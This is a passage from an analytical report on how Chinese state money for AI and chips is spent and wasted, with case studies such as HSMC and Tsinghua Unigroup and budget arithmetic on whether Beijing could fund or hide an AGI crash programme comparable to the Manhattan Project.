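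The American case also shows how poorly purchasing records can reflect frontier research. During the same eight months, OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, which it had funded mainly with investors' money. An analyst in Beijing who studied only the Pentagon's 300 contracts would have learned almost nothing about the most important American AI advance of the year.

More recent American figures could mislead the same analyst in the opposite direction. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, about 250 times the yearly PLA total above. Potential value is the most that agencies could spend if they used every option in a contract. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) separates it from the money that agencies have legally committed. In Brookings' 2024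 review, agencies had committed $675 million, against a potential value of $4.6 billion. The American ceiling and the prices in Chinese award notices reflect different stages of spending, just as a fund's target and its paid-in capital reflect different stages of fundraising.

### When a purchase is a subsidy

A government can support a company by paying more for its products than they are worth to the government, as China does openly through rules that favour Chinese-made goods. It can also buy products it does not need, which is harder to detect because the tenders look like ordinary ones.

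Suppose a city sets up a centre to collect training data for robots (all figures are invented). The centre buys 100 humanoid robots for 60 million yuan, and its staff guide them through household and factory tasks while cameras and sensors record their movements. Over three years the centre sells 20 million yuan of data, then sells the used robots for 10 million. Leaving aside wages and rent, the city has lost 30 million yuan. The robot maker has made 60 million yuan in sales, which it can show to investors as proof of demand.

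The tender would show only the 60 million, not the 30 million subsidy. To calculate the subsidy, an analyst would need the centre's accounts and would also have to know whether the robot maker got the data at a low price. The data could matter more than the sales to a city pursuing AGI through robots.

China also used government purchasing as industrial policy long before the current interest in AGI. DiPippo and colleagues trace efforts to promote "indigenous innovation" through government orders back to 2006. Beijing formally dropped some of these preferences in 2011, after pressure within the World Trade Organization, but kept less direct ones. Favouring local AI suppliers is therefore not unusual for a Chinese city.

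### Which tenders would matter

Governments usually fund frontier research through grants or share purchases rather than procurement contracts, because they cannot specify the product in advance. The PLA's published AI contract awards for 2023 and 2024 are accordingly small. Including an allowance for missing prices, they total about 5 billion yuan, roughly a thirtieth of what DeepSeek raised from investors in 2026.

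Newer Chinese purchasing rules create one partial exception by letting agencies share the cost of research and then make the first purchases of the resulting technology. If an agency used them to pay one laboratory for several years of large training runs, with a general model as the only result, the tender would be good evidence of a state AGI project.

A large computing contract would probably begin with a statement of need, a type of notice that the PLA classified more than half the time in 2020. Civilian agencies may be less secretive, and a contract that large is hard to hide from suppliers, so tenders from the industry ministry and the telecoms operators are a better place to look than the PLA's.

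## Why state money often fails to become AI capability

An analyst who traced every yuan of state money to a company still would not know what the company could build with it. Some recipients steal the money or go bankrupt. Others spend it to please the local officials who supplied it, or buy the same equipment as hundreds of competitors and leave it idle.

### A chip factory that made no chips

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), registered in November 2017, planned a 128 billion yuan plant in Wuhan's Dongxihu district to make 14- and 7-nanometre chips. A lower number means a more advanced process, so the 7-nanometre chips would have put HSMC ahead of SMIC, whose best product in early 2021 was still a 14-nanometre chip, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021).

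HSMC hired a former research director of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, as its chief executive. In December 2019 it celebrated the arrival of its first lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, but soon pledged it to a local bank for a loan of more than 500 million yuan (South China Morning Post, *China's semiconductors*, 2021). A court had already frozen part of the company's land after a contractor complained of unpaid bills. The chief executive resigned in June 2020, and a month later local officials admitted that most of the funding was missing. A district-owned company took over in November. In February 2021 HSMC, which had not made any chips, asked its remaining staff of more than 240 to resign.

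| Stage of the money | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Planned investment | 128 |
| Received from all sources by July 2020 | About 15.7 |
| Capital the private owner promised | 1.8, none of it paid by March 2021 |
| The district government's initial investment | 0.2 |

Most of HSMC's 128 billion yuan never existed. Peng wrote in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that the whole sum had "vanished", which overstates the possible loss about eightfold. It is less clear how much public money was lost. KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* refers to billions of yuan of public money, far more than the district's first 200 million. Loans and later payments may explain the difference.

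ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* calls the HSMC project a fraud and says its founders had no background in semiconductors. They still attracted money, which shows how little some local officials could check. Wuhan's government claimed that HSMC had the only lithography machine in mainland China able to make 7-nanometre chips, but an industry source quoted by Caixin said SMIC had about ten. Physical equipment is usually better evidence than an announced sum, but in this case it was misleading too.

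Other state-backed chip projects failed too. The South China Morning Post reported more than ten failures in two years, including a $3 billion plant in Nanjing. A veteran investor told the Chinese news site 36Kr, in an investigation KrASIA published in English, that local governments tend to absorb the loss quietly when they discover a fraud, so some frauds may go unreported.

This is weaker evidence about national money. HSMC could not apply for central funding because it had not completed the required steps for its second phase, such as acquiring the land. So central screening kept some money out of the project, even if only through paperwork requirements.

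### Debt and corruption closer to the centre

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that grew out of Tsinghua University, had real engineers, products and customers. Its assets rose from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with Qin (2025), *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*. Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, paid for much of this growth with short-term debt. He bought two Chinese designers of phone chips for 16.2 billion yuan, 51 per cent of the network equipment maker H3C for $2.5 billion, and a French maker of chip connectors for about 2.3 billion euros.

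These businesses could not produce cash as fast as the debts fell due. Tsinghua University began withdrawing in 2018, and Unigroup could not sell new bonds once investors stopped expecting the university to rescue it. The group defaulted in November 2020, entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021 and passed to new owners a year later.

In May 2025 a court sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) reports that he and an associate took more than 470 million yuan of state assets by buying property cheaply. He also cost the state more than 890 million yuan by giving business to associates on generous terms, and cost a listed company about 46 million. Qin reports that the offences mainly concerned a science park and the building of a campus for the memory-chip maker YMTC. Some of what looked like spending on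 a national champion therefore went to the chairman's associates.

The total comes to about 1.4 billion yuan, less than half a per cent of Unigroup's peak assets. The court said that Zhao had returned the money he embezzled. Bad investment and heavy borrowing did far more damage to the company than theft. But a company can default and still keep its factories and engineers, and Unigroup's chip businesses passed to the new owners with the rest of the group.

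In July 2022 the authorities also began investigating the Big Fund's former president, Ding Wenwu, along with Lu Jun, who had run the firm that manages the fund's money, and Wang Wenzhong, a partner in one of its sub-funds. In September they began investigating Ren Kai, a vice-president of the management firm. The Communist Party expelled Lu in January 2023 for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, according to Ann Cao's *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*. His case then went to prosecutors, who had to decide whether to charge him, according to Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023). At that time the authorities had announced no results for the other three.

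None of these accounts includes a figure for the fund's losses, so the scandal is no basis for estimating what share of the fund's money was wasted. Ann Cao reports that more than 67 per cent of the fund's money went to chip manufacturers such as SMIC and Hua Hong. Bribery may have made those investments more expensive or led the fund to back some weak companies, but much of the money reached chipmakers.

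Beijing's response to the corruption is better evidence of its priorities than the corruption itself. An industry ministry official had taken over the fund by March 2023, according to Caixin's *China’s Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Gets New Chief* (2023). The third phase, the largest so far, followed fourteen months later. *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) presents it as a sign of determination. Leaders knew about the scandal and still put far more money into chips, which is good evidence that they give chips a high priority, whatever they want the chips for.

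### How twenty-year money becomes impatient

Honest and competent managers can also fail to turn state money into research. Many state funds are supposed to provide patient capital, which can wait 15 or 20 years for a return. Leia Wang argues that by the time the money reaches a company, investors often want results within three to five years, because the money passes through a chain of investors who each add conditions.

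1. The national fund has a long life, but it passes money to regional funds and private managers.
2. Local officials usually change posts every three to five years. They prefer investments that show measurable progress before their next review.
3. Many of them also require the company to bring some of the money back to the local economy. The company may have to open a branch or a factory that its research doesn't need.
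4. Private fund managers have to repay their own investors. Chinese funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and fewer companies can now list on a stock market, so managers look for other ways to get their money out.

The usual way out is a redemption clause, which makes the company buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a listing deadline. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include one. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable, and founders who cannot pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors.

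In a hypothetical case, a robotics start-up receives 100 million yuan from a city-backed fund, agrees to spend 60 million of it on a local factory, and promises to list within five years. That leaves 40 million for research. If the start-up misses the deadline, a redemption clause requires it to repay the investment with simple interest of 8 per cent a year, a total of 140 million yuan, when it is least able to pay. The founder would therefore be unwise to spend the 40 million on an idea that might take ten years.

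The courts have added to the pressure. According to Wang, guidance from the Supreme People's Court requires investors to use a buy-back right within six months after it takes effect. An investor who would have given the company another year now risks losing the right by waiting, and has a reason to act before other investors do.

Wang's account relies partly on a few weeks of interviews, mostly anonymous, with private investors, former employees of state companies, advisers and start-up staff, who have reasons to complain about officials. But DiPippo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from policy documents and official data. They see short fund horizons and limits on where funds may invest as part of the system's design, and doubt that stricter supervision will remove them.

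The strongest laboratories can avoid these terms. In 2026, DeepSeek's private investors agreed not to sell for five years and gave up their votes, the opposite of a redemption clause. Funding on such terms therefore probably does the most harm to young companies that have no other choice, including some that might have found a different route to AGI. This harm is hard to see because nobody records the research that founders decide not to attempt.

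### Everyone buys the same thing

When Beijing names a priority, provinces and cities rewrite their funds' mandates to match, and private investors and founders follow. State funds back many companies in many places, but those companies often do nearly the same work. Wang gives three examples from AI and one from an earlier industry.

| Field | Entrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | About 500 ventures, 2015–2019 | Roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020 |
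| Large language models | At least 130 models by mid-2023 | Some developers have closed, changed business or accepted lower valuations |
| Data centres | More than 500 projects, 2023–2024 | More than 100 cancelled, many others little used |
| Humanoid robots | More than 150 manufacturers within two years | Still unknown |

Crowding is a particular problem for frontier models, because training one takes a great deal of computing power in one place. If 130 developers shared the country's AI chips equally, each would have less than 1 per cent of them. Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, one of the larger competitors, called the contest between models a significant waste of computing power. He would benefit from having fewer rivals, but this calculation supports his claim.

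Crowding can also push up share prices without helping the company. After the industry ministry promoted humanoid robots in late 2023, state and private investors rushed into Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou. Secondary trades, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones, reportedly valued it at more than 15 billion yuan. The sellers receive the money from such trades, so Unitree can't spend it on robots.

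Wang also relays that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in the past two years, a figure critics cite as a sign of a bubble. Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million Chinese companies with AI keywords in their registrations. If the two counts use similar definitions, about 6 per cent closed in two years, which is unremarkable for small firms.

### Idle data centres

Much of the reporting on China's empty data centres goes back to two investigations, the first published by *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025. According to TechSpot's summary of it, companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) adds that Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 per cent of the new computing power was unused.

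The second estimate comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), in which four sources said that centres were running at about 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. This agrees with the first estimate of 80 per cent unused, but neither figure is a measurement. They may agree because both repeat the same industry talk.

Reuters also counted cancelled projects in government procurement documents and found 11 in 2023 and more than 100 in the following 18 months. A city that cancels a project before buying the servers saves most of the money, so a cancellation is not necessarily a waste. Cities lose more on centres that they finished and cannot fill.

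The same documents show 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in such centres in 2024, up from 2.4 billion in 2023, and another 12.4 billion by July 2025, mostly in Xinjiang. This is a lot for local governments but much less than the large companies spend. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than three times the 2024 figure, so even if every centre in the 2024 documents had stood empty, China would have lost less computing power than Tencent buys in a few months.

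According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, local officials wanted quick, visible projects, and many put centres in remote areas with cheap power. Those sites suit training, which can run anywhere, but are too far from users for services that must respond quickly. As the centres opened, demand was moving from training to these services. According to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, had already warned in April 2024 that regions were building to suit equipment suppliers' sales plans rather than market demand.

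Some of the computing power was also hard to use. Officials had quietly told many state-backed projects to prefer Chinese chips, and The Star explains that hardware from several Chinese brands is difficult to connect into large clusters. A centre could therefore own thousands of chips but have no large cluster that an AI developer would want to rent.

### Why chips can be short while centres stand empty

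By the autumn of 2026 computing power in China looked scarce, judging by DeepSeek's rising server prices. This differs from the estimates of 20 to 30 per cent use partly because those describe mid-2025, and demand has grown since.

But idle centres can coexist with a shortage of chips. Suppose a region has 100 centres with 1,000 chips each, and three-quarters of the chips are idle (invented numbers). That leaves 75,000 chips unused, but a laboratory that needs 20,000 connected chips in one place cannot use them, because no site has more than 1,000. It will pay a high price for new chips instead.

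A chip shortage can leave data centres empty, so empty halls don't prove that demand is weak. Goldman Sachs found that new centres were filling slowly, partly for lack of chips.

Beijing wants to connect the underused data centres and sell their spare capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* names two obstacles. Data takes time to travel between distant sites, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips run on different software, so a program written for one must be changed to run on the other. A network could therefore use many idle chips for smaller jobs, such as answering hospital queries, well before it could help anyone train a frontier model.

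Officials also choose data centre sites for reasons unrelated to AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the new five-year plan treats data centres as a source of electricity demand, and Beijing hopes that centres in the west will use surplus solar and wind power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Cheap power also helps AI developers, so this does not rule out an AGI drive, but a new data centre in the desert may owe as much to energy policy as to AI.

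### Waste that ended in strong companies

The strongest argument against dismissing state money is that earlier wasteful spending left behind world-leading firms. Hundreds of electric vehicle firms failed before BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars in 2025, against Tesla's 1.64 million. Wang argues that the price war forced the survivors to cut their costs so far that foreign rivals struggled to match them. She expects something similar in AI, where competition has cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 per cent.

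The chip industry is the closest precedent for state funds. Wang credits the Big Fund's first phase with helping to build up SMIC, YMTC, and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech. State investors also backed the memory maker CXMT. Huawei's planned output of AI chips for 2026 shows how far the industry has come. DiPippo and colleagues criticize the system but still describe China's gains in priority industries as "impressive".

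It is unclear how much of this the money caused. Chen reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. When the state supplies nearly all the capital, nearly every company will have state shareholders, whether it succeeds or fails. American export controls also helped by giving Chinese chip buyers a reason to choose local suppliers.

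The study by Beraja and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of state money. In it, state-backed AI firms began weaker than privately backed ones but then raised their software output faster. The study does not test whether subsidies made companies more productive. Firms backed by state funds from their own area did better than those backed by funds from elsewhere, which SCCEI suggests may reflect officials' knowledge of local companies.

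A firm that grows faster from a low base can still remain behind. Suppose a private-backed firm triples its software products from 30 to 90, while a state-backed firm grows by 500 per cent, from 10 to 60. SCCEI says that state-backed firms did not overtake the others in total output, and that it remains unclear whether the gains in innovation justify the money. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the money from the choice of firm. An official who picks a start-up may also help it win government contracts, and a count of software products does not measure their quality.

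The precedents also apply less well to AGI. Electric cars, memory chips and lithography had known designs and paying customers, and Chinese firms had to learn to make them well and cheaply, whereas nobody knows how to build AGI. The shake-out in electric vehicles also took about ten years, which would be too slow for a government that believed it was in a race. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI success, was funded by its founder's hedge fund until 2026, so it owes little to the state funds that later bought its shares.

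### What a discounted yuan is worth

For a single data centre, a rough formula turns spending into useful computing:

useful computing = money spent ÷ cost multiple × share in use

The cost multiple is the price the centre pays for computing power divided by what a foreign buyer would pay for the same amount. Goldman estimates it at two to four. At a multiple of three, a city that spends 1 billion yuan on a centre with domestic chips gets computing power that would cost about 333 million yuan abroad. If a quarter of the capacity is in use, the city uses only about 83 million yuan's worth. A technology company that bought the same chips and kept them 75 per cent busy would use 250 million yuan's worth.

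Taking each billion at face value would overstate useful computing about twelvefold for the city and about fourfold for the company. Neither discount applies to a chip factory, where some early spending teaches engineers to make the next generation of chips. A single waste rate for all Chinese state money would be meaningless, so analysts should discount each channel separately, with the largest discount for local data centres.

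Capability can also rise without new spending if the network sends work to idle centres or better software lets different types of chips work together. An estimate of China's computing power based on this year's budgets would miss that increase. Beijing could use capacity that local governments have already paid for, although some of the chips are ageing.

Waste is a much poorer guide to what Beijing wants. A crash programme would deliberately fund duplicate projects to save time, and would attract swindlers as HSMC did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks large-scale waste is 90 per cent likely under a crash programme and 95 per cent likely without one. Seeing waste would then lower the analyst's estimate that a crash programme exists from 10 per cent to about 9.5. The cancelled data centres and bankrupt chip makers are therefore very weak evidence that the government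 is not racing.

Officials' response to the half-empty local computing centres is more informative. So far they have tightened approvals for new centres and told local governments to avoid duplicate investment, which are ordinary ways to control spending. A government in a hurry for AGI would be more likely to move the best chips from those centres to one site and let a single laboratory use them, even if the cities that paid for them objected.

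## What an AGI crash programme would cost and whether it could be hidden

How easily Beijing could hide a crash programme depends mostly on the programme's size. A year's work by a secret team of 200 researchers might cost little more than the entire Hangzhou venture fund. A project on the scale of the atomic bomb would cost more than the entire central science budget.

### An American estimate

The most explicit estimate is for the United States. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a project that the US government starts and that pools private companies' chips. It would spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. They put those shares at 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 per cent for NASA, or $122 billion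 and $244 billion a year today.

At the higher rate, three years of spending would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with performance per dollar rising 30 per cent a year. A dollar of Nvidia H100 hardware performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and using less precise arithmetic doubles the resulting speed. A second method, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run up to July 2025.

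They assume ample money and political support and leave out the price rises that such large orders would cause. Their figure for electricity, 7.4 GW, also looks low, because they assume that chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed use 40 per cent of their full power. A busy chip can use much more at that speed.

The estimate has also aged quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), forecasters expect AI investment in the United States to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026. American companies may therefore spend more than twice as much that year as Berg and Ho allowed for a national emergency project.

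Apollo's share of GDP depends on which spending is counted. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, an earlier report from the same US congressional advisory service, puts it at 0.4 per cent, the same as the bomb. That report counts only the $3.0 billion that went to Apollo in 1966, out of NASA's $4.5 billion. Counting all of NASA would give 0.6 per cent, so the difference in scope explains about half the gap between the two sources. The 0.4 per cent figure is the safer yardstick because both sources give it for the bomb.

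### The same shares of China's economy

China's GDP was 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily's *China's GDP surpasses 140t yuan for the first time* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, output was 5.7 trillion yuan higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Adding the two gives about 146 trillion yuan ($21.7 trillion) for the latest four quarters. The table compares the American peaks with the sums in earlier sections. The company figures are those for the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four, which may overstate a full year.

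| Yearly spending | Billion yuan | Share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's peak share (Berg and Ho) | 1,170 | 0.8% |
| The Manhattan Project's peak share | 584 | 0.4% |
| Capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 557 | 0.38% |
| ByteDance's 2026 capex, upper figure | 470 | 0.32% |
| Central science budget, 2026 | 426 | 0.29% |
| Reported national data-centre plan | 400 | 0.27% |
| Tencent's capex | 326 | 0.22% |
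| State AI research and guidance fund investment | 75–310 | 0.05–0.21% |
| National AI fund, spread over 13 years | 4.6 | 0.003% |

China's national AI fund would take about 127 years to spend what a programme the size of the Manhattan Project would cost in one year. Even the highest estimate of state research and fund investment is about half that one-year cost, and it covers thousands of companies.

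However, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together already spend at nearly the Manhattan Project's rate, without any visible order from Beijing. If the data-centre plan goes ahead, spending on it will run at about two-thirds of that rate for five years. Spending on this scale no longer looks exceptional for AI, so the total matters less than who decides how to use the chips.

Export controls would also reduce the computing power the money buys. By Berg and Ho's method, 584 billion yuan ($87 billion) a year for three years would pay for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ operations at world prices. Domestic chips, which Goldman puts at two to four times the cost, would cut the run to between 1 and 2 × 10²⁸ operations, still roughly 25 to 50 times the largest run up to mid-2025.

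### How Washington hid the cost of the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a government hiding a crash programme in its own budget. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building the bomb would cost about $400 million. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes a letter in which Bush wrote that defending the request before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He suggested that Roosevelt ask Congress for money to spend at his own discretion.

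The army first paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had voted for other purposes, such as the Corps of Engineers. By 1944 that was no longer enough, so officials briefed a few congressional leaders, who put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service, citing the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, and others, says that even the leaders "remained completely in the dark". Edmondson's version is more convincing because she draws on the memoir of a senator who describes his shock at hearing about the bomb.

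Cost overruns made the secret harder to keep. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate, and officials had to keep asking for more money. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described one such request in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The department's "expediting production" funds had run short, and it needed to transfer money from other funds. Patterson told a closed session that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several questions.

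By then many members of Congress knew that something large was under way. The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble finding workers, and constituents had told them about it. Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee that controlled military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads, which would account for the money without revealing its purpose. There were also smaller leaks, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

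Chinese officials would find the spending easier to hide than American officials did during the Manhattan Project. China's finance ministry publishes so few spending categories that officials would not need to invent a vague budget heading like "expediting production". But workers, suppliers and people living near the sites would be as hard to silence as they were in 1945.

An AGI programme would also have better cover than the atomic bomb project did. According to Edmondson, Engel realised something was happening at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, because the army would not let him visit. A data centre has ordinary civilian uses, so officials could show visitors round it and truthfully say that it serves hospitals.

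### Three sizes of programme

The smallest programme worth hiding is a research team. Suppose it has 200 researchers, as many as Wuhan AI Research planned to employ, and 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips. At an invented 3 million yuan each, the researchers would cost 600 million yuan a year. In October, an eight-chip server cost 19 million yuan in China, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price the chips would cost about 2.4 billion yuan, or roughly 600 million a year if they last four years. The total is about 1.2 billion yuan a year.

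The next size up is a single frontier training run. The largest up to July 2025 trained xAI's Grok 3 with an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By Berg and Ho's method, a run that size needs a cluster of roughly 58,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The hardware would cost about $2.6 billion (18 billion yuan) at world prices. If it lasts four years, the run uses up only about $180 million (1.2 billion yuan) of its value. Neither figure includes staff or failed attempts. With Chinese chips, the cluster would cost 35 to 70 billion yuan. A run ten times as large would need ten times as much hardware.

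The largest programme is a national build-out at the Manhattan Project's peak share, 584 billion yuan a year for several years. The next table shows how much of each state account the three programmes would take. The defence figure comes from *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%* (Zhao, 2026), and those for treasury bonds and state capital from the finance ministry's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026).

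| Account | Size (billion yuan) | Research team | Cluster for one run, at world prices | National build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence budget, 2026 | 1,910 | 0.06% | 0.9% | 31% |
| Special treasury bonds for "major national strategies" and security, 2025 | 800 | 0.15% | 2.3% | 73% |
| Policy banks' project capital, 2026 | 800 | 0.15% | 2.3% | 73% |
| Central science budget, 2026 | 426 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 137% |
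| Central state capital budget, 2025 | 130 | 0.9% | 14% | 450% |

**The cost of a research team** could be hidden almost anywhere. *Sci-tech Force Strengthened Amid GDP Growth in 2025* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports that China spent 3.9 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, and the team would cost 0.03 per cent of that. The central government underspent its science budget that year by about 10 billion yuan, enough for eight such teams. A university, a military institute or a state company could employ the researchers. Outsiders would be more likely to notice that well-known scientists had stopped publishing or attending conferences than to notice the spending.

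A single training run would also fit, especially in accounts that mix many kinds of project. The special treasury bonds paid for more than 1,400 projects in 2025, averaging under 600 million yuan each, so an 18-billion-yuan cluster would be an unusually large entry if the ministry published a full list. The defence budget or a telecoms operator such as China Mobile could absorb the cost less visibly. The cheapest way would be to borrow a private company's cluster for 100 days, since Tencent's capital spending in one quarter was more than four times the cost of the hardware.

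A single run would leave only modest physical signs. On Berg and Ho's figures for server power, 58,000 H100 chips need about 80 megawatts, including cooling. Less efficient domestic chips might need 270 to 810 megawatts. RedNote plans a 600-megawatt centre, so the secret site could look much like an ordinary commercial one in satellite images. A purchase of 58,000 chips would be harder to overlook, since the 42 clusters in China's computing hubs have around 10,000 each. Chip suppliers and rival buyers would know about an order that size, though they might not know its purpose.

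**A national build-out** would not fit in any one account without crowding out much of its normal spending. It would cost more than four times the defence budget's 2026 increase of about 125 billion yuan, so hiding it all there would force the armed forces to give up weapons or pay. Adding it to the science budget would more than double a budget that analysts already watch closely. Science's share of central spending has risen only from 8 per cent in 2008 to 9.4 per cent (China Daily, 2026).

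Beijing could split the cost. If defence, the treasury bonds, the policy banks and the telecoms operators each covered a quarter, each share would come to 146 billion yuan a year. Local and central spending on industry could cover some of it too. MERICS reports that national spending on resource extraction and industry rose by 78 per cent between 2019 and 2024, the latest year available at the time of its analysis, far faster than spending on science. An outsider working only from published totals might well miss a programme spread like this.

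The programme's physical effects would be much harder to hide. At the earlier estimate of 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, 584 billion yuan would pay for about 3.6 GW of new data centres every year, compared with New York City's average electricity use of 5.7 GW. The first year's hardware, bought at three times world prices, would provide about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s. Huawei and Cambricon plan to make a combined 1.25 million AI chips in 2026, so the programme would need at least 40 per cent of their output, and more if their chips are weaker than an H100. Alibaba, Tencent and other buyers would then run short of chips, and some of them have to explain their spending to foreign shareholders every quarter.

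The finance ministry's report contains slight evidence against a crash programme in 2025. Spending from the central state capital budget fell by 16.6 per cent, mainly because the government withdrew part of its capital from one or more investment funds, which the report does not name. It would be odd for a state in a hurry to build AGI to withdraw this money if it could have gone towards that goal. But a government with a secret programme could still have done so, either as cover or for routine reasons.

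### The American budget as a check

State accounts are a poor guide to AGI efforts in the United States, where outsiders know much more about who is building frontier models. The federal government spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development, according to The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology*. It paid for about 18 per cent of American research and development in 2022, down from an average of 55 per cent between 1953 and 1990. An analyst in Beijing who searched the federal budget for AGI would find ordinary research grants and small military contracts, but no sign of the world's largest AI effort.

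Most of that effort is private. The Congressional Research Service puts AI infrastructure spending by the big technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025, twice the federal research budget. This was about 1.4 per cent of American GDP, based on the GDP figure implied by Berg and Ho's numbers, and more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Stargate's backers launched their $500 billion plan for up to 20 data centres at the White House, but it uses no public funds, as Brian Chen notes in *The Big AI State*, a paper for the research institute Data & Society.

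Chinese government accounts are probably a somewhat better guide to China. The government's science and technology budget for 2025 was equal to about 32 per cent of national research spending, though some of that budget pays for things other than research. But the largest Chinese spenders on computing are private companies, as in the United States, so the American example applies to them too.

The same analyst could make the opposite mistake by reading about federal policy instead of the budget. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, and the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. Chen describes an administration that leases federal land for data centres, speeds up their environmental reviews and buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain. The Congressional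 Research Service reports that federal agencies have taken stakes in private companies, lent them money or obtained voting rights in them, and that many of these companies work in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing.

In June 2026 The Wire China reported that the Trump administration was said to be discussing taking a stake in OpenAI and other large laboratories before they listed on the stock market. By July the White House had published no details. A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would go much further by requiring certain AI companies to hand over half their shares to a public fund, which would get votes and seats on their boards.

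These facts have plausible explanations other than a state takeover for an AGI race, though together they could look like the early stages of one. American analysts would probably treat a Chinese ministry's acquisition of half of DeepSeek and seats on its board as strong evidence of such a takeover. The Senate bill, which is only a proposal, is meant to share the profits of AI with the public. Chen argues that the data-centre policies reduce risk for companies that already have plenty of private money, and the stakes in mineral and chip companies have industrial and security purposes that do not depend on AGI. Britain also launched a £500 million state fund for AI start-ups in 2026 to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

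An analyst who relied on the American budget would therefore miss a huge private effort, and one who relied on the government's shareholdings would infer more state direction than the public record supports. Foreign analysts of China could make both mistakes. A state stake in DeepSeek may be as weak a sign of a national AGI plan as a federal stake in a chip maker is, and the absence of AGI from China's science budget reveals little about what ByteDance is building.

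### What the arithmetic can exclude

Neither the national AI fund nor the growth in the science budget is large enough to pay for a crash programme by itself. The science budget's increase for 2026 is 39 billion yuan, 7 per cent of what China would need to spend to match the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Anyone who claims that Beijing is funding such a programme has to show that the rest of the money comes from bank lending, state companies or the military.

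The published accounts cannot rule out a secret research team, a single training run, or a large build-out spread across several accounts. Ruling out the build-out would require data on chip deliveries, electricity use and construction. If the state built the data centres openly, even that data would not show whether officials privately wanted them for AGI.

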